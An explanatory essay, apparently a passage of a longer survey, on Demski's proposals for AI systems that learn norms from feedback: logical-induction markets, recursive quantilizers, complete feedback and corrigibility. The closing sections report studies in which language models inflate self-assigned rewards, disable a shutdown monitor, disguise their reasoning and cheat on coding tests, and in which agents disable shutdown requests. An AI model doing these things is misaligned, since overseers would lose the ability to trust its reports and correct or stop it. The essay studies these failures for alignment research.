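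A Bayesian learner can update on any statement, including feedback about its hypotheses such as "a1 is not the true hypothesis", but its regret bound covers only its predictions of what it will observe. After someone deletes a1, nothing limits how badly the learner might predict the next deletion. Demski calls this "a pretty big hole in Bayesian learning theory" and wants loss bounds for as many types of feedback as possible, including uncertain feedback.

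The two-level design fills part of this gap. Labels on programs are data for the judge, so the same derivation bounds the judge's loss in predicting them, though not its loss in predicting complaints about the judge itself. But rewarding a system for predicting labels also rewards it for learning people's mistakes. Reinterpretable feedback is supposed to deal with this. Demski calls it a more radical suggestion because it requires a theory of how a system learns to learn. It is hard to say what a loss bound would measure if the meaning of the feedback can change.

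In the comments under the agenda, Demski described a less formal target, which is that nobody should be able to expect another mechanism to do better. Anyone who could say what the other one did better could tell the system, which would then take it into account. This is like a regret bound against every improvement that people can put into words. It works only if the system interprets the advice correctly and gives it the right weight.

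### When a prediction is also evidence

Demski returned to the market idea in his 2025 post on judgements. Bayesian theory usually separates predictions, which an agent supplies, from evidence, which its environment supplies. A betting market similarly separates the people who bet from the judge who settles the bets. But Demski points out that a judge is equivalent to another trader with unlimited money, because declaring a claim true has the same effect as offering to buy every share in it for a dollar.

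A less certain source of evidence could then be a trader that pushes the price only part of the way, or that has limited money to spend. Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can serve as a prediction, evidence, or both. If Alice buys a share at 40 cents, she is predicting that the price will rise, and her purchase is also evidence that earlier, lower prices were wrong. If Bob later buys it from her for 60 cents, his purchase is evidence for her prediction and a new prediction of his own.

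Demski places traders on a scale from collectors to investors. Investors buy what they expect to sell for more, while collectors buy what they consider valuable in itself. The deductive process is a pure collector. Occam traders, which buy claims in proportion to their simplicity, are nearly pure collectors too. Some of their purchases make a profit when the claim is proved. Others are of claims that nobody will ever prove or refute, and these only nudge the market towards simplicity, which people outside the system have some reason to trust.

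The deductive process can have unlimited money without wrecking the market because it never reverses a ruling. It only moves money from the traders who bet against its eventual ruling to those who bet on it. Demski thinks a trader that always enforces a minimum price of five cents for some claim might be equally safe. The two could not both have unlimited money, though, because the deductive process will sometimes refute a claim that the other trader is keeping at five cents or more.

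Developers can train a model on mathematics because they can check its answers. On less clear-cut questions, Demski argues, people may have no stronger evidence about the answer than the reasoning provides. A system should then treat each argument as a judgement that carries some weight but should be checked against other evidence. This adds to the case for process-level feedback, because checking the reasoning can expose hidden faults and may provide the best evidence available when nobody can check the answer.

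### What grounds the market?

Demski also suggested that logical induction describes how philosophy works. A philosophical intuition is evidence for or against a theory, but other intuitions can overturn it. A commenter objected that proofs eventually correct the market in mathematics, while nothing seems to ground the conclusions in philosophy except the intuitions a person started with. People who start with different intuitions would then reach different conclusions, even about questions that seem to have objective answers.

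The commenter had made the same objection to reflective equilibrium, the method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for moral reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person begins with judgements made in suitable circumstances, looks for general principles that might accommodate them, and can revise both the judgements and the principles until they fit together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, models a community whose members all reason this way. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the members deliberated.

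That result supports the commenter's prediction that people will reach different conclusions, though it can't show whether any of those conclusions is correct. Two logical inductors can likewise agree about everything the deductive process settles and still price a claim differently forever if the process never settles it. In Demski's scheme, somebody outside the market also has to decide which traders deserve unlimited money. He accepts that this choice is itself a judgement that reflects which sources people already trust. For a system that learns norms, those sources would include the people who teach it, and the market provides no way to check whether the choice was good.

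## Can one system meet all nine criteria?

Demski included a design in *Learning Normativity* because he feared that the nine criteria might otherwise look impossible to meet. He built it from quantilizers, a kind of mild optimiser that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a "safe distribution" of actions that people assume are rarely catastrophic, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. An ordinary optimiser instead picks the highest-scoring action it can find, even if that action exploits a flaw in the score.

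Suppose a safe distribution consists of 100,000 equally likely plans, and ten of them would be catastrophic. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses among 1,000 plans. Even if all ten catastrophic plans have very high scores, the chance of picking one is only ten in 1,000:

risk after selection ≤ risk in the safe distribution ÷ fraction selected

0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 1%

A similar limit applies to costs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% of a safe distribution has an expected cost of at most ten times that of drawing from the whole distribution. But Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the guarantee keeps expected cost low only if the safe distribution's own expected cost is low.

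In practice the benefits are mixed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared approximate quantilizers with full optimisers and with programs that imitated human players. The three test environments included a pinball game in which a player can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The optimisers exploited the flawed score in all three, and the quantilizers did better. But imitation beat the quantilizers in two environments, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

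### Selection that repeats until nothing changes

A quantilizer needs a scoring rule, a safe distribution and a setting for how strictly to select. If people fix all three, the system isn't learning at all levels. In Demski's design, each candidate therefore supplies all three, along with an answer to the user's question. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw three candidates at random.
2. Take the scoring rule from one, the safe distribution from another and the strictness setting from the last.
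3. Use them to select a new candidate.

Many such selections produce a new population of candidates. The process repeats until it reaches a stationary distribution, a mix of candidates that another round leaves unchanged. The user then draws a candidate and reads its answer.

This lets people give feedback at any level, because the system treats all feedback as evidence about candidates. "This answer is wrong" counts against candidates that give that answer. "Users don't want flattery" counts against candidates whose scoring rules reward flattery. "An angry user's rating is weak evidence" counts against candidates that would approve of a scoring rule that gives angry ratings full weight.

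Many populations can be stable, and Demski expected lots of them to be crazy. The process reaches different ones depending on where it starts, so the system learns by changing its confidence in different starting populations. To do this, it has to run the whole process from each starting point, which would take an enormous amount of computing.

Demski assessed the design against his own list:

| Criterion | Demski's verdict |
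|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain feedback | Missing, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | "A big failing" |
| No perfect loss function | Very significantly addressed |
| Learning at all levels | Very significantly addressed |
| Between-level sharing | Significantly addressed |
| Process-level feedback | Significantly addressed |
| Whole-process feedback | Somewhat addressed |
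| Learned generalisation | Significantly addressed |

The design did not meet the criterion of reinterpretable feedback because it used a fixed rule to turn each piece of feedback into evidence about candidates. Even if the system learned that a rater was careless before lunch, it would keep treating his verdicts the same way.

Whole-process feedback was incomplete because people couldn't properly correct the starting population. Malign candidates there could select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs, then disappear. By the time the population was stable, there would be no malign candidates left for people to object to. People could delete such candidates from the starting population, but no earlier selection had produced them, so the system couldn't learn from the deletions which ways of selecting to avoid. Deleting malign programs from Solomonoff induction one at a time has the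 same weakness.

### Reading the same feedback again

Three weeks later, Demski tried to fix both failures in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The candidates are now question-answering systems, which can provide a scoring rule or a safe distribution as well as an answer to the user's question. People provide the scoring rule and safe distribution for the first round, and candidates provide them afterwards.

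The first scoring rule takes people's feedback literally. Later rules reassess the same feedback and can also use people's comments and the context. If a rater calls an answer "bad" before lunch, the first rule counts the verdict in full, but later rules may discount it. Demski hoped that this would let the system reinterpret feedback completely without ever being able to ignore people, because the process always starts from their literal feedback.

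The feedback also includes candidates that people have labelled "ok" or "bad" after inspecting their code or watching them run. Candidates learn from these examples how to inspect one another, so people's criticisms of the starting candidates can generalise.

After each round, the system would learn to approximate the population with less computation. Demski took this step from iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's version, a person answers hard questions with help from the current model, and the next model learns to imitate the result. This keeps a person in charge of every step, but how well people can break problems down may limit the system. Demski wanted his system to improve on people's methods of reasoning too, wherever they would endorse the change.

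He acknowledged that his version carried a serious risk. After many rounds with too little feedback, the system may become sure that people are mistaken about something important and stop listening to them about it.

Rohin Shah thought that any system that learns at all levels faces a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of interpreting everything that follows. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't improve how it interprets feedback over time.

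Demski's answer was to restart training whenever new feedback arrives, using all the feedback collected so far. The system takes all of it literally in the first round, then reinterprets it in each later round using what it learned in the round before. Its interpretation improves from round to round, but the order in which the feedback arrived doesn't matter.

Suppose 60 hurried raters approve of a flattering answer and 40 careful raters reject it. Someone later adds a note that hurried verdicts are unreliable. After a restart, the first round still favours flattery because it counts the verdicts literally. The second round can reverse that result if the candidates selected in the first round apply the note. But if the candidates that favour flattery also tend not to apply notes about raters, the second round will repeat the mistake, as will every restart until people add enough feedback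 to change the first round's result.

Restarting therefore solves the problem of order, but the literal reading must still be good enough to produce candidates that can improve on it. Shah asked whether the first few pieces of feedback would still determine the first population and lock in a bad interpretation. Demski replied that all the feedback would determine the first population. They did not discuss it further, and Shah suspected they had different versions of the proposal in mind. Demski also accepted that restarting after every interaction would be impractical, and offered it as an ideal for real systems to approximate.

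Another way to improve on a literal reading is to use a better model of communication. John Wentworth, the commenter who had suggested treating feedback as an attempt to communicate, developed the idea in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*. In his example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can say only that it is round, that it is red, or "This is not a pipe". If she says it is red, Bob should conclude that she has the triangle, because she would have called the circle round. "This is not a pipe" can then mean the blue square, although its literal meaning doesn't help Bob identify the object.

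Demski had objected that such a system might never outgrow its built-in model of communication. Wentworth suggested that the system could treat its own source code as another message from its designers and look for mistakes in it, but this seemed very difficult to Demski. Demski's own design also starts with a fixed interpretation, though a cruder one. The system is supposed to outgrow it, but he could not show that it would do so in the right direction.

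### Why repeated selection loses its guarantee

Demski had begun to doubt quantilizers by the time he published the second design. In the example above, selecting from the top 1% raised the maximum risk from one in 10,000 to 1%. If the result becomes the safe distribution for another round that is just as strict, the bound becomes:

0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 100%

A bound of 100% doesn't limit the risk of catastrophe. The actual risk may be lower, because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which catastrophic candidates always rank near the top. But the argument for using quantilizers was that they limit the risk even in that case. Milder selection, such as choosing from the top half each round, only delays the problem. The bound still passes 100% in the fourteenth round, and the design calls for repeating the rounds until nothing changes.

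Demski hoped that better scoring rules might make each round safer than the one before. If the first round had a 1% risk and the risk halved with each later round, the total would stay below 2%, however many rounds there were. But he could not show that the improvement would be fast enough. A commenter on the post suggested stopping the process unless each new candidate at least halved the estimated risk. Earlier candidates would have to make those estimates, though, and one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

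He also worried about drift. A poor scoring rule may select a poor candidate, which then supplies a poor scoring rule for the next round, and the design doesn't necessarily correct this. If each round has a 1% chance of going wrong and later rounds never repair the damage, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without an error is about 37%. The process can recover from small errors if the candidates are already good enough at recognising and correcting them. The safe distribution therefore has to start the process close to the right values, with very high probability.

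A quantilizer may be unable to find a good candidate and keep its safety guarantee. For every capable candidate with the right values, there may be many with different values that are just as consistent. Suppose only one candidate in a million fits the feedback well enough to keep the process on course, while one in 10,000 is catastrophic. To find the good candidate, the quantilizer has to select from roughly the top millionth. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.000001, or 100. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee is already lost in the first round. Demski did not think these problems were necessarily fatal, but he saw them as a sign that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point.

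### When a model grades itself

Demski's second design partly protects against self-serving judgements, because a separately drawn candidate always does the scoring. Removing that protection can have bad results, as Africa and Ting found in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025). They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

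They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward, so it could earn the maximum for any answer by grading it perfect, and would earn less by grading an imperfect answer honestly.

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards, its accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades for summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't affect it. The difference of 0.37 is a better measure than the full 0.92 of how far the grades were inflated because they set the reward. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the accuracy measure, which compares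 a summary's wording with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score.

Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time.

The experiment shows how quickly a learner can go wrong when its own judgement determines its reward, but it doesn't directly test Demski's design, because the self-rewarded models received no outside feedback. Having another candidate do the scoring stops a candidate from directly raising its own score, but both candidates come from the same population. If most of that population scores too generously, drawing them separately won't help.

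### Letting people correct any part of the system

By November 2024 Demski was working with logical induction, in which traders' bets set a system's beliefs. He had complained that quantilizers select a single candidate, so they can't combine several with different expertise, as a market can. He proposed what he called complete feedback, meaning the person training the system can insert any trader into the market.

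Demski contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where people can reward a system's behaviour but can't object directly to a hypothesis, such as one that defines reward as a button press. In the market, they could add a trader that bets against the hypothesis. That trader can cancel another trader's influence by predicting its trades and making the opposite ones.

Demski called this a simple, weak notion of corrigibility. If the system expects its trainer to say that doing nothing is best, it will start doing nothing straight away, so it gains nothing by avoiding the instruction. A trainer who wants it to carry on until told to stop can word the feedback to apply only from the moment it is given. The system accepts all past feedback but doesn't have to trust everything it expects to hear later. It should learn to distrust feedback it could get only by manipulating people.

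Demski argued that complete feedback is necessary for safety "in some sense", because incomplete feedback always leaves some harmful hypotheses that people can't rule out. But he said it isn't sufficient, because a hypothesis that already has enough influence might manipulate the trainer into reinforcing it, and the trainer would have to notice and give feedback against it. A system that distrusts corrupt feedback might also modify itself to ignore it, which would be very bad if it was wrong about which feedback was corrupt, while one that trusts such feedback might have a reason to manipulate people. Demski left open how to avoid both dangers.

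One commenter objected that logical induction is about beliefs, while corrigibility is about desires. The commenter found it strange to call an AI system correctable because people can make it believe that the sky is green. The commenter also thought a design should keep beliefs and desires separate, since people can find a plan desirable but implausible, or the reverse.

Demski replied that logical induction can represent desires as well as beliefs, and that complete feedback would matter even for a system that only made predictions. Predictions affect the world when people act on them. If people will follow any forecast they are given, several forecasts may each come true, and the system is effectively making a decision when it picks one. Users can also turn a predictor into something like an agent by asking it what they would do if they were about to achieve some goal.

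The commenter accepted that something should choose between forecasts that would each come true, but still worried about correcting a system against its own training. If a trainer inserts a trader that bets on a green sky, the trader will lose money as observations come in, and its influence will fade unless the trainer keeps giving it money. Correcting values may not meet the same resistance, since observations don't determine what the system should want.

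The commenter also questioned whether complete feedback is necessary. Demski assumes that the system can consider a wide enough range of hypotheses to include harmful agents. The commenter thought that even a superintelligent system might not need such a range if its predictive part used a limited class of models. Complete feedback would then be less important, because that part would contain no scheming hypotheses to rule out. The dispute depends partly on whether a limited class of models can predict well enough, which neither had shown.

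### A narrower way to make systems accept correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) addresses a smaller problem than letting people correct every part of a system. Its method changes the system's goal so that the system has no reason to resist updates that arrive through designated channels.

Suppose a robot's direct route is worth 10 points if nobody interrupts it, but only 1 if it accepts a likely shutdown request. A detour to a button that disables such requests lowers the trip's value to 8. If the robot has to obey requests, it will take the detour, because 8 is better than 1. Hudson lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The new goal then scores each route as if the robot would refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 1, going direct and accepting scores 11, going direct and refusing scores 10, and taking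 the detour scores at most 9. The robot therefore goes direct and accepts shutdown if someone requests it.

This works if the robot considers only the score for its current action. Hudson proved that, for nearly any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, the transformed version accepts updates and, under some conditions, performs as well as the original until an update arrives.

Hudson trained agents on a similar task in a simple grid world, 64 times for each method. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in the other, close to the maximum because shutdown requests came only about 90% of the time. No other method reached 10%. Agents that had to obey requests disabled them first in 63% and 80% of runs in the two settings.

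Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they meant to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced this to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests 92% of the time, because the method makes a system accept correction but doesn't improve its original goal.

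These results are stronger than any for Demski's designs, which he never tested, but Hudson's method meets fewer of Demski's criteria. It doesn't help a system work out whether an update was a mistake or what its sender meant. People also have to decide in advance which channels to designate and who may use them, while Demski wanted the system to keep learning which feedback is legitimate.
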